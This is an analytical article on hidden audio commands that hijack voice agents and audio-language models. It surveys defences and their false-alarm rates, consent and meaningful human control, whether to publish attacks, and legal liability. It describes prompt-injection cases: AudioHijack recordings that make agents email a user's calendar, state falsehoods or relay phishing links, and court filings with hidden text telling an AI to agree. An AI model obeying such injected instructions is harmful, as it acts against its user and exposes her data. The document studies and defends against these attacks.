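WaveGuard did poorly against AudioHijack, the attack that disguises its changes as echo. An audio-language model does not produce a transcript to compare, so Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to possible replies. They report an AUC below 0.6 for each of four distortions. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless recording, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers think the distortions fail to remove the artificial echo. Hiding part of the recording from the model worked better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. But when they set the detector to miss attacks and wrongly flag harmless recordings at equal rates, both rates were still 21 to 36 per cent.

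### Checking who is speaking

A voice check would reject many hidden commands. However, Liu and colleagues, who studied instructions played over a user's speech, consider it impractical for many voice agents. Several people may use the same agent, some only briefly, and each would have to record a voice sample first. Voice imitation, such as SUAD's, can also defeat the check.

Liveness checks test whether the sound comes from a living person. One system that Ning and colleagues describe, VocalPrint, uses radar to detect vibrations in the speaker's throat, and another compares the sound with a recording from a microphone worn on the throat. A command from a loudspeaker should fail either test, however well the attacker disguises it. But the radar is bulky and uses a lot of power, and few people would wear a throat microphone for routine commands. Checking the sound against video of the speaker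 also requires precise sensors, according to *SUAD*. A person who talks through a speech-generating device would presumably fail a liveness check too, because their voice comes from a loudspeaker.

Liu and colleagues designed a defence that needs no voice samples. It separates the user's speech from any other sound, then compares the two voices. If the second voice belongs to someone else and says something that could be an instruction, the system blocks it. Laughter and short interjections should pass.

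The defence detected up to 96 per cent of attacks, depending on their type. The average success rate across the benchmark's ten attack types fell from 49 to about 14 per cent. The rate for the high-frequency type fell from 71 to 2 per cent, but the rate for the type based on DolphinAttack fell only from 82 to 34 per cent.

To measure false positives, the researchers mixed harmless instructions with background sound from six places. The system wrongly flagged between 0 and 1.5 per cent of instructions at a station, in street traffic, on a bus and in a park, but 14 per cent in a cafeteria and 35 per cent in an office meeting. It misclassified other people's conversation as injected commands. Loudness does not explain the errors, since a busy street can be louder than a meeting.

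The method also needs two different voices. Liu and colleagues warn that it may fail if an attacker replays or clones the user's voice. If a command arrives while nobody is speaking, the system would have no second voice to compare.

### Recognising a known advertisement

Amazon uses acoustic fingerprints, which are compact summaries of particular recordings, to stop Alexa from responding to its own commercials. Amazon Science's *Why Alexa won't wake up when she hears her name* describes the method. Software measures the energy in overlapping frequency bands over short stretches of time, producing a grid of numbers. It adds and subtracts the numbers in each two-by-two block and stores one bit for whether the result is positive or negative. The fingerprints of two different recordings of the word "Alexa" differ in about half their bits. If they differ in far fewer, the software treats the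 recordings as the same, even after a television loudspeaker and a noisy living room have altered the sound.

Most Echo devices store audio fingerprints of a few commercials that Amazon expects to be on air, so the device can ignore them without waking. Amazon's servers check the sound against a much larger collection. They also compare each request with some others arriving at about the same time. If it matches requests from at least two other customers, the servers treat it as a broadcast and send the device back to sleep. They keep the new fingerprint for a while in case the recording plays again. In 2018, Fortune reported Amazon's claim that this stops 80 to 90 per cent of devices from responding to a broadcast the company did not expect.

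Advertisers have to help keep their commercials from waking devices. In *Audio Fingerprinting*, Amazon asks them to submit television commercials at least 12 business days before the first broadcast and to put other sound before and after the wake word. For advertisements that play on an Alexa device itself, Amazon recommends leaving out the wake word because it has no reliable way to keep the device from waking itself.

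Fingerprinting works well against a broadcast prank, even if nobody in the audience notices it, but not against a command made for one person, because that command matches no other customer's request.

### Warning and inspecting the model

Chen and colleagues also tested defences inside audio-language models. They added a warning to the model's prompt, with examples of harmless and injected recordings. This lowered AudioHijack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for every kind of misbehaviour except phishing links and refusals of harmless requests. Liu and colleagues found that warnings in the prompt reduced attacks on Qwen3-Omni-Flash less than separating the voices did.

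Prompting the model to check its own reply against the user's request caught 28 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless replies. The check worked better when the reply was openly malicious. It almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or report hearing nothing, because a model that is not under attack sometimes gives the same replies.

Inspecting the model's attention worked much better. AudioHijack draws attention away from the user's request and towards the recording. Chen and colleagues measured the difference in attention between the two throughout the model and trained a simple classifier to recognise the pattern. The classifier reached 98 per cent precision and 93 per cent recall.

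They then tested an attacker who knew about the inspection and adapted to it. Precision fell to 90 per cent and recall to 69 per cent, so the inspection missed 31 per cent of attacks, up from 7 per cent. The attack became less effective, but by no more than ten percentage points. The inspection also requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a model through a programming interface would depend on the provider to run the inspection.

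### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is injected, and that a detector catches 96 per cent of injected commands and wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of the others. In 1,000 commands, it would on average catch

1 × 0.96 = 0.96 injected commands

and wrongly flag

999 × 0.015 ≈ 15 harmless ones

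which makes about 16 false alarms for each injected command caught. The table repeats the calculation with the false positive rates that Liu and colleagues measured.

| Background | Harmless instructions wrongly flagged | False alarms per injected command caught |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 0% | 0 |
| Street traffic | 0.5% | 5 |
| Bus | 1% | 10 |
| Park | 1.5% | 16 |
| Cafeteria | 14% | 146 |
| Office meeting | 35% | 364 |

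The station's false-alarm rate of zero comes from only 200 instructions, so the true rate there could be as high as about 1.5 per cent. The table also favours the detector by using 96 per cent, its best result for any type of attack. The rate of one injected command in 1,000 is invented, and surely too high for most homes. At one in 100,000, the false-alarm rate measured in the park would mean about 1,560 false alarms for each attack caught.

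Precision depends on the share of test samples that are attacks, so a precision of 98 per cent is compatible with these numbers. If half the samples in the attention test were attacks, its results imply a false positive rate of about 1.9 per cent. If only one sample in 1,000 were an attack, the same classifier would give about 20 false alarms for each attack it caught.

If two detectors with the rates in the example made independent mistakes, requiring them to agree would wrongly flag only about 0.02 per cent of harmless commands and still catch 92 per cent of attacks. In practice, the conversation in an office meeting might cause errors in both at once.

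For a household that gives ten commands a day, a false positive rate of 1.5 per cent means about 55 false alarms a year, or one a week. That is tolerable if the assistant only asks a question each time. It is much worse if the alarm turns off the microphone, as the *SUAD* paper says some defences may do. An attacker could then disable the assistant by setting off the alarm.

### Limiting what an agent may do unasked

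Some hidden commands will get past any of these detectors, so the damage depends on what the agent can do without approval. To steal a user's appointments in the AudioHijack tests, the attacker needed the agent to read the calendar and send an email. An agent summarising a recording needs neither tool, so the application can withhold both until the summary is finished. It could also let the agent send email only to existing contacts. The theft would then fail even if the attacker completely controlled the model's reply.

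Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a hijacked model may skip its usual confirmation step. The limits also have to match the possible harm. An assistant could let any voice lock a door but require approval to unlock it. For payments, a daily limit of $20 caps the day's loss at that amount, while a limit of $20 per payment would let an attacker take $200 by playing the command ten times.

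Such limits work equally well in a park and in an office meeting because they do not depend on the sound, but they make the agent less useful. Someone who wants to send meeting notes to a new client has to approve the address first, and a small daily limit is inconvenient for people who shop by voice.

They also cannot prevent harm from the reply itself. An agent that can only talk can still pass on a phishing link to the user.

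## Consent and human control

When a voice agent follows a hidden command, it acts in its user's name on an instruction that she did not give and could not have heard. If the agent sends an email from her address, the recipient has good reason to believe she sent it, even though she never agreed to it and had no chance to refuse.

Installing a speaker that responds to any voice hardly amounts to accepting strangers' commands that nobody in the room can hear. An owner who puts such a speaker in her kitchen accepts that visitors may use it and that it will sometimes mishear, but she can expect to hear what they ask for. If a guest says "unlock the front door", she can object or tell the speaker to lock it again.

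### Influencing a person and operating a machine

Hidden commands resemble subliminal messages, words or images too faint or brief to notice consciously. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) mentions subliminal messaging as a classic example of influence that bypasses a person's rational deliberation. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking what was affecting the decision.

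A subliminal message has to influence a person to have any effect. Suppose a film shows a soft drink too briefly for viewers to notice. The image sells nothing unless someone buys the drink, and a viewer who hates the taste probably won't. But if the soundtrack contains a hidden command to order a case of the drink, her smart speaker places the order while she watches, whatever her tastes.

By the definition above, the hidden command did not manipulate the speaker's owner, because it did not influence any of her decisions. Susser and colleagues write that people who discover they were manipulated realise that they had not understood their own motives. The owner understands her motives and can truthfully say that she never ordered anything, but she has to get the shop to believe her.

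Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation undermines autonomy by leading people towards ends they have not chosen, or by making them act for reasons that are not their own. They add that even well-meant manipulation is harmful because it damages the process of deciding, whatever the result. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, counters that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether a technology reduces autonomy.

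A hidden command takes away the owner's authority to decide what her device does in her name, even if the result helps her, as when the device sets an alarm she had forgotten. She can still deliberate as well as before, so she may not have lost any autonomy in that sense. "Consent" therefore describes the problem better than "autonomy" does.

Some hidden commands also influence the user through the machine's reply, which may deceive her. AudioHijack, for example, made models state falsehoods or pass on phishing links. Susser and colleagues count deception as a form of manipulation. They also observe that people stop paying attention to a technology once they are used to it, which suggests that a user may be less wary of a false statement from her own assistant than of the same statement from a stranger.

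In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, Carter and Palermos start from the hypothesis that a laptop or smartphone can, in the right circumstances, be part of its owner's mind. They argue that, to the extent that this is correct, law and ethics should treat intentional harm to such a device as a kind of personal assault.

A man with a failing memory may rely on his phone's calendar the way other people rely on their memory. A hidden command that changed one of his appointments would come close to tampering with his memory, but few hidden commands would do that. One that emailed a copy of his calendar to a stranger would be more like reading his diary, since the calendar would still work as before.

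### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it for the principle that people should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that the principle lacked a detailed theory, so engineers could not design for it. They proposed two necessary conditions for such control and suggested applying them to civilian systems too, such as self-driving cars.

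The tracking condition requires a system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate the person from the result. The system must also respond to the relevant facts. Getting the right result once is not enough, because the condition also covers what the system would do if the facts or reasons were different.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and the software was tracking the snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

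The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for it.

The word "tracing" comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver. He may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. If someone had secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person.

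### A podcast that sends out a calendar

Suppose a woman gives her voice agent a podcast episode to summarize while she listens. Someone has altered the recording, so the agent looks up her appointments for the next three days and emails them to an address she has never seen. Chen and colleagues got three open models to do this in most trials.

Her agent would meet the tracking condition if both of these statements were true:

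- If she wanted her appointments sent and asked for it, the agent would send them.
- If she did not want them sent, the agent would not send them.

The first claim may well be true, but the altered podcast shows that the second is false. It was already false the day before, when the agent had made no mistakes, because the agent would have acted the same way if the recording had arrived then.

The failure occurs when the agent determines what it has been asked to do. It processes her request and the podcast as one sequence and responds to patterns that usually accompany a user's request. Like the snow in the photographs, these patterns can appear without the thing they usually accompany, and the attacker has produced them for an action she does not want. The later steps work as designed, so the calendar returns the right days and the email arrives. Making these tools more reliable would make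 the theft more likely to succeed.

No agent identifies its user's wishes perfectly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. An agent that occasionally plays the wrong song could pass, but not one that sends private appointments to strangers whenever a recording contains the command to do so.

The agent does respond to the attacker's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals, for example when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Their definition requires a system to track the relevant reasons but doesn't specify whose reasons those are. Without the word "relevant", it would put the hijacked agent under the attacker's meaningful control. Applying the condition therefore requires a moral judgement about whose wishes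 count, which is easy for the woman's own calendar but harder for a speaker that a whole family shares.

Whether the tracing condition fails depends on what the people involved know. The table sets out one plausible version of the case.

| Person | Knows what a recording can make the agent do | Expects to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who built the model | Yes | No, regards email as the application developer's business |
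| Developer of the application | No, believes the model ignores instructions in recordings | Yes |
| User | No | Only for what she asks for |
| Podcast producer | No | No |
| Attacker | Yes | Yes, and stays anonymous for that reason |

In this version, nobody who built or chose the agent both has the knowledge and feels responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap in weapons, where programmers know the machine's limits but leave the decisions to commanders, who accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Microsoft responded to the AudioHijack results by stressing that models are often part of larger applications. That response shows how such a gap could arise, but does not establish that one exists at Microsoft.

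Only the attacker fits both columns. As with the tampered brakes, that is a good reason to blame the attacker. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to ensure that someone along the chain is able and motivated to prevent the harm, and the attacker is trying to cause it.

The tracing failure is much easier to repair than the tracking failure. If the application's developer reads the AudioHijack paper, understands it and releases the agent unchanged, the developer fits both columns and the tracing condition holds, but the agent will still email the calendar. To repair tracking, the developer has to change either the agent or its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car unable to deal safely with cyclists could use a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Withholding the email tool while an agent processes an outside recording applies the same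 idea.

### Can a person in the loop control what they cannot hear?

System designers say that a person is "in the loop" when an automatic system cannot complete an action without them, or at least gives them a chance to intervene. The woman with the podcast has no reason to intervene, because all she can hear is a podcast. Yet she seems to be in the loop, since she is in the room, started the task, and could stop the agent with a word.

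Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two reasons why being in the loop is not enough. People may be able to influence one part of a process but not a morally more important part. Or they may lack the information or options they need, as when an operator's whole job is to press a button in response to a light. The woman has both problems, because she controls the request but not the recording, and she doesn't know that the recording matters.

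She therefore has no control over the hidden instruction. But she could control the action if the application showed her the email and waited for her approval through a channel that the attacker could not reach. Seeing a stranger's address would be enough for her to refuse, even if she knew nothing about altered audio.

Asking a user to approve each action works only if her answer depends on what she wants. One way to measure this is to take the percentage of wanted actions she approves and subtract the percentage of unwanted actions she approves. Suppose she approves 98 per cent of the emails she wanted to send and, out of habit, 90 per cent of the ones she did not (both figures are invented). The difference is only 8 percentage points, so her approval depends very little on her wishes, even though she is asked every time. If she approved only 5 per cent of the unwanted emails, the difference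 would be 93 points.

She could also exercise some control in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on an automatic system to avoid collisions. Pilots should check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and a pilot who skips the check may be responsible for a later crash. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

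A person setting up a voice agent can check whether it has access to her email, if the settings make this clear, but she cannot reasonably check whether its model follows instructions hidden in podcasts. It would be unfair to say that she accepted that risk by pressing "agree".

### Is this ordinary computer intrusion?

On one view, hidden voice commands require better security but no new ethics. When malicious software copies a calendar from a laptop, the data leaves by wireless signals that nobody in the room can see or hear. Few people would say that this raises a new problem about consent, because the intruder has simply used someone else's computer without permission. A thief who steals the calendar with a command hidden in a podcast has done the same thing, and the victim has lost the same information.

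AI agents that read text have the same weakness as voice assistants. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* describes website instructions that are hidden from human visitors but trick agents into following them. However, a signal is not wrong merely because people cannot perceive it. A garage-door remote sends its command by radio, and people accept this because the door is supposed to open only for the right code.

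The best reply starts from that code, which most shared speakers do not require. They accept commands from any voice, and this is tolerable in practice because everyone present can normally hear who is speaking. A child who orders toys can expect a parent to object, and a visitor who tries to unlock the safe has to give the command in front of the host. Computer networks never had this check, which is one reason their designers needed passwords and encryption. On this account, a hidden command differs from malicious software on a laptop because it gets past the people in the room, who may be the speaker's only safeguard, rather than past technical safeguards.

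This is an inference from how the devices work, and manufacturers may never have planned to rely on the household in this way. People in the room are also a weaker check than the reply suggests. They mainly deter those who would be embarrassed to be caught, and only when someone is home. They could not deter Burger King, whose commercial gave its command aloud in front of millions of viewers, and the speakers answered before anyone could object.

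Some of the newest attacks don't involve playing sound aloud. If an agent fetches a recording from a web page and processes it as a file, nobody would hear even a plainly spoken command. This is ordinary prompt injection with sound in place of text, and the objection holds completely. The podcast is a mixed case. The woman was listening and would have noticed a voice telling her agent to email her calendar, so the attacker had to disguise the instruction.

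The reply therefore holds for a shared device in an occupied room, where a hidden command can cause a harm that is unusual in other intrusions. When a speaker's history contains an order that nobody heard, the natural explanation is that someone in the house gave it. A parent may blame a child, or a couple may blame the cleaner. Malicious software on a laptop seldom leaves a record that looks like a family member's spoken request.

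If audibility has been the safeguard against unauthorized commands, anyone who gives a voice agent access to money or locks has to replace it with another. Liu and colleagues go furthest, treating the user's voice as the only thing in the room that an agent should trust. That would solve the problem, but it would also stop the agent from obeying a guest who wants the heating turned up.

### What the device has the power to do

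The same hidden command can be trivial or ruinous depending on what the device controls. Turning on a lamp without the owner's consent is still an action she did not authorise, but she can turn it off again. A simple formula separates the effect of hiding the command from the effect of the device's power:

expected loss = s·(1 − r)·L

Here s is the chance that the device carries out the command, r is the chance that somebody hears the command and prevents the harm, and L is the loss if nobody does. As an invented example, suppose s is 0.6, the device can spend $20, and people stop half of all audible commands.

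| Command | Device can spend | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Audible | $20 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = $6 |
| Hidden | $20 | 0.6 × 1 × 20 = $12 |
| Audible | $2,000 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 2,000 = $600 |
| Hidden | $2,000 | 0.6 × 1 × 2,000 = $1,200 |

Hiding the command doubles the expected loss, and raising the spending limit multiplies it by a hundred. If people stopped only one audible command in ten, which may be more realistic for actions that take a few seconds, hiding the command would increase the expected loss by 11 per cent.

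In one respect, the formula understates the effect of hiding commands, because it covers only one attempt. A household that hears a strange order will probably unplug the speaker, so an attacker who uses audible commands may get only one chance. If nobody hears the commands, the attacker can repeat them for months, until someone notices a bill or an unlocked door.

People in the room cannot object to a hidden command because they do not perceive it, so their presence does not amount to consent. This alone does not show that hidden commands are a grave danger, because the danger depends on what the device can do without approval. A plainly audible command, or a false email that fools the owner, could exploit the same powers.

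### People who never chose the device

Unlike the owner, a guest, a child or a patient in a hospital room often did not choose to have a microphone nearby and may not know it is there. They also lack most of the owner's means of control, because they cannot change the settings, the notifications go to someone else's phone, and they would have to ask to see the request history.

Even without an attack, an accidental activation can record a guest. A hidden command also removes the guest's chance to object at the time. A guest who hears the host say "record this conversation and send it to my brother" can protest or leave, but will go on talking if the same command is inaudible. The host, unlike the guest, could at least have read about the smart speaker's weaknesses before buying it.

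A guest can also deliver the command. Chen and colleagues describe the user as an "unwitting delivery channel" for the attacker, and a visitor whose phone plays an altered video near her host's speaker would be in the same position. If the command opened the host's door, neither of them would know that the visitor had helped.

Children cannot give informed consent, and someone else usually decides which devices they live with. They may hear a high-pitched signal that their parents cannot, but they have no way of knowing that a whine from the television is an instruction, and adults may not believe them if they complain. Liu and colleagues warn that intense ultrasound can also cause discomfort or damage hearing if researchers do not control it. Their volunteers gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time, but bystanders in a real attack could do neither.

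Hospital patients may be unable to leave the room or unplug a voice agent beside the bed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the required level of responsiveness depends on the setting, and that a healthcare robot should respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. By the same reasoning, the voice agent should respond to the patient's wishes even though the account belongs to the hospital. If it is the patient's only way of calling a nurse, a defence that silences it after a suspicious sound could do more harm than the attack.

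An agent that obeys only registered voices is harder to hijack, but a visiting carer may be unable to use it. A reasonable compromise would let anyone operate the lights or call for help, but reserve recording, messages and locks for people who have proved who they are. Visitors would still be near a microphone they did not choose, so the host should tell them about it and be willing to unplug it.

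### Whether to publish working attacks

The two main 2026 papers on hidden instructions take different approaches to publication. Chen and colleagues released their code, data and samples of the altered audio. They had reported the weaknesses to Mistral AI and Microsoft, and they argue that the benefits of raising awareness outweigh the risks. Liu and colleagues also reported their findings to companies, including the makers of Doubao and Qwen, but do not claim that any of them has fixed the problem. They say they remove ready-made attack scripts and deployment settings from what they release, but their paper names the equipment they used to play the inaudible commands.

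Publishing an attack gives the people responsible for a device the knowledge that the tracing condition requires. A developer who has never heard of AudioHijack has no particular reason to keep the email tool away from recordings. Secrecy also protects users poorly, because an attacker may find the same weakness independently. Liu and colleagues write that relying on obscurity "is not a sufficient safety strategy".

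Working code also lets other people check the inventors' claims. Lepori and Firestone needed the 2016 team's code for their listening experiments, and someone could use the published AudioHijack code and samples to run the listening test that the paper lacks. Without working attacks, engineers can only test their defences against their own imitations.

The case against publishing attack code is that it helps people who could never have written it, since running a program takes much less specialist knowledge than working out how to compute an AudioHijack recording. Vendors also cannot always fix the weakness. A company can update a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, or replace the microphones in speakers it sold years ago. Bystanders bear part of the risk but have no say in whether the code is published.

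No attack has been confirmed since researchers began publishing this work, which suggests that publication has not led to widespread abuse. But for most of that time, assistants could do less damage than an agent with access to email could.

Researchers can achieve much of the benefit of publication without releasing everything to everyone at once. They can explain the principle, report success rates and describe defences in a paper, which gives a developer enough information to decide to restrict an agent's tools. They can share the working code with affected companies and others who build or test defences, then publish it once a repair is available. When no repair is possible, as with microphones already in people's homes, there is a stronger case for withholding a ready-made tool. There is also a stronger case for publishing the finding, because owners can protect themselves only by limiting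 what the device may do.

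## Legal responsibility

A British television viewer complained that an Amazon commercial had made their Echo Dot order cat food. In the commercial, a man said, "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food." The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates British advertising, examined whether this line was socially irresponsible. Amazon confirmed that the device had started an order that day and that the viewer had cancelled it immediately. The company said that it marks its commercials so that devices ignore them, and that it automatically cancels any order the customer does not confirm. The ASA accepted this and rejected the complaint.

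Nobody lost any money, so the ruling does not establish who would have paid if the order had gone through.

### An order that nobody in the house placed

Suppose a stranger uploads a video containing a hidden order for $60 of cat food, followed by a hidden "yes" timed to answer Alexa's question. A woman plays the video, and the shop charges her card.

The stranger is the obvious person to blame but may be impossible to find, while an advertiser is easier to trace. In Lewis Silkin's *Alexa, we have a problem*, a lawyer commenting on the cat-food case expects that the ASA would uphold a complaint against an advertiser who used such a trigger deliberately, repeatedly or on a large scale. Burger King's commercial would have been a good test of this prediction, which comes from one law firm. The ASA can stop an advertisement but does not award the viewer compensation.

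The video platform probably owes her nothing. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's videos is generally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, and nobody at the company would have heard this command. Television companies check commercials before broadcasting them, but these checks have limits. Clearcast, which clears British television commercials, told the ASA that it had relied on Amazon's assurances about confirmation and about the technology that stops devices from responding.

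The shop may say that the woman ordered the food herself. Courts usually judge an agreement by how each side's conduct would look to a reasonable person, and the shop saw a confirmed order from her account. She can answer that neither she nor anyone acting for her placed it. No court appears to have ruled on a purchase made by a hidden command, so it is unclear which argument would win.

If a hidden command makes a smart speaker order cat food, the owner can probably avoid a dispute by cancelling the order. Consumers in the EU and Britain can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. Bank transfers have no such cooling-off period, but under EU law a payment is authorised only if the payer consented, and the provider's record of the payment does not necessarily prove consent. This matters because a hidden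 command appears in the speaker's history as an ordinary request.

She could also face a claim from someone else, for example if her hijacked agent emailed a colleague's private details to a stranger. In most countries, the claim would depend on whether she had been careless. Playing a podcast would hardly count as careless, but ignoring a warning that her agent follows instructions in recordings might.

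### What counts as breaking in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a police database to sell what he found. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database and had not entered any part of it that was off limits to him.

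A smart speaker that obeys any voice has no access control at the microphone. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar compare a similar problem with chatbots to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. The thief has done something wrong but has not entered the house. They also note that other passages in *Van Buren* could support a broader reading, under which obtaining forbidden information is enough to violate the CFAA.

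*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applies the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to a hidden voice command. In its hypothetical case, a man who has abused his former partner buys a television commercial in the area where he thinks she now lives. The commercial contains a sound that people would not recognise as meaningful but that makes her voice assistant publish her location on social media.

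A prosecutor could use another provision of the CFAA, which forbids knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage to a computer without authorisation. The sound is a command, the woman's phone is a computer, and Calo and colleagues suggest that the damage requirement would be met if the man then found and attacked her. Courts have read "transmission" broadly, as in *United States v. Mitra*, which applied the provision to a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system.

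The defence could reply that the man did not bypass any security, since voice control is an intended feature of the phone, and that the harm was to a person, not to the phone. It could also cite *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler discovered that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order triggered a win. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to treat his conduct as hacking. Calo and colleagues conclude that the two sides' arguments are perhaps equally strong.

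The CFAA's definition of "damage" favours the defence. It covers impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system, and Albert and colleagues report that courts generally do not count disclosure of confidential information alone. A command that emails a copy of someone's calendar to a stranger leaves the calendar intact, so it probably would not qualify. Music that keeps Alexa from detecting its wake word fits the definition better because it makes the assistant unavailable, even though it takes no data.

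This result is awkward because a guest might play such music to keep a host's speaker from listening to her. Calo and colleagues raise the same problem with makeup that fools facial recognition. If courts interpret the law broadly enough to cover people who trick driverless cars, it may also cover people who are protecting their privacy and researchers who test products for weaknesses. Calo and colleagues therefore want Congress to clarify the law and exempt such research.

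Even if the CFAA applied, it would be of little use to the woman with the cat food. A private lawsuit usually requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year, with exceptions for cases such as physical injury. She would need 84 orders at $60 each to reach that amount, and the price of the food may not count, because according to Albert and colleagues, the Supreme Court indicated in *Van Buren* that the loss has to come from technological harm.

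Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits hidden voice commands better. It covers anyone who causes a computer "to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The attacker does not have to get past a password or any other barrier. A defendant could still claim that an owner who leaves a speaker open to any voice has consented to anyone using it. But a defendant who spent hours making a command inaudible would find it hard to argue that he believed he had the owner's consent.

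### A shopping agent in court

In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western United States had to decide who "accesses" a website when an AI agent does the shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an optional assistant that can buy things on Amazon for the user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and a lower court had ordered it to stop.

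The appeals court cancelled that order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that access means entering a computer system, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before the court, the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's system with the assistant's help. The court was also wary of a reading of the law that could make ordinary users criminals.

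This reasoning is difficult to apply when the user did not ask for anything. If the woman's speaker is her tool, she is the one who entered the shop's system, but she did so unknowingly, and the CFAA punishes only intentional access. Albert and colleagues had already identified this gap in prompt injection, where the person who opens the malicious page has been tricked. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article by Khanna, reaches a similar conclusion about an attacker who plants words in his own web page. He does not go through any access control himself, and the agent has valid credentials for each one it encounters.

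A prosecutor might find an answer in the same judgment. The court asked whether Perplexity had used the assistant as a tool to gain entry, and Smith left open whether a company might control an assistant closely enough to do so. An attacker who dictates both the order and the "yes" controls that purchase far more closely than Perplexity controlled its customers' shopping, so the speaker could naturally be called his tool. No court has yet accepted this argument for a hidden voice command. Smith limited the ruling to the facts of the case and expressly did not decide liability in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs.

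A voice check could also strengthen the prosecution's case by giving the device an access restriction it otherwise lacks. Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that getting round an AI system's coded restrictions is unauthorised access, much like typing database commands into a website's search box to extract hidden records. He acknowledges an objection from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump". A voice check that any similar voice can pass may be only a speed bump, but using a cloned voice to pass a stricter check looks more like using a stolen password.

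A pending lawsuit may settle part of the question of legal responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts let OpenEvidence, a medical search company, pursue computer-fraud claims against its rival Doximity. The case involves alleged prompt injection, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. But OpenEvidence accuses Doximity of questioning the system directly, so a ruling need not decide who is responsible when an attacker reaches a machine through an unsuspecting user.

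Other rules can sometimes punish a hidden instruction without any finding about access. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes a man who filed court papers in Connecticut with white text on a white background, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The judge noticed the odd gaps on paper and sanctioned him under rules requiring documents to be filed in good faith. A fraud charge could similarly be used against someone who profits from hidden instructions, because fraud law is mainly concerned with dishonesty and gain.

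### Rules against subliminal messages

Broadcasting law has long forbidden subliminal messages. These rules seem made for hidden commands until one looks at whom they protect.

| Rule | Operative words | Who has to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| EU audiovisual directive, Article 9 | Commercial communications "shall not use subliminal techniques" | Not stated |
| UK Communications Act 2003, section 319 | "conveying a message to viewers or listeners, or of otherwise influencing their minds" | People |
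| US broadcasting policy, 1974 | "subliminal perception" | People |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" | People |

The British rule applies only if the audience is unaware, or not fully aware, of what has happened. The woman with the cat food was unaware, but the video conveyed its message to her speaker and did not influence her mind. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) declared that such broadcasts are contrary to the public interest whether they work or not. Its policy would therefore cover a failed attempt to influence viewers, but it still concerns human perception.

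The EU directive is the most open to interpretation because Article 9 does not define a subliminal technique. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes stimuli "too brief or subtle to be noticed", which fits a hidden command well. A regulator might treat a hidden command in a commercial as a subliminal technique. That would be a new use of a rule meant to protect viewers from persuasion, and it would not cover a prank with no commercial purpose.

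The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on them two days later, and penalties took effect that August, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines do not bind courts. Their examples of subliminal techniques include sounds below the threshold of hearing, as Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes, so an inaudible signal can fall under Article 5.

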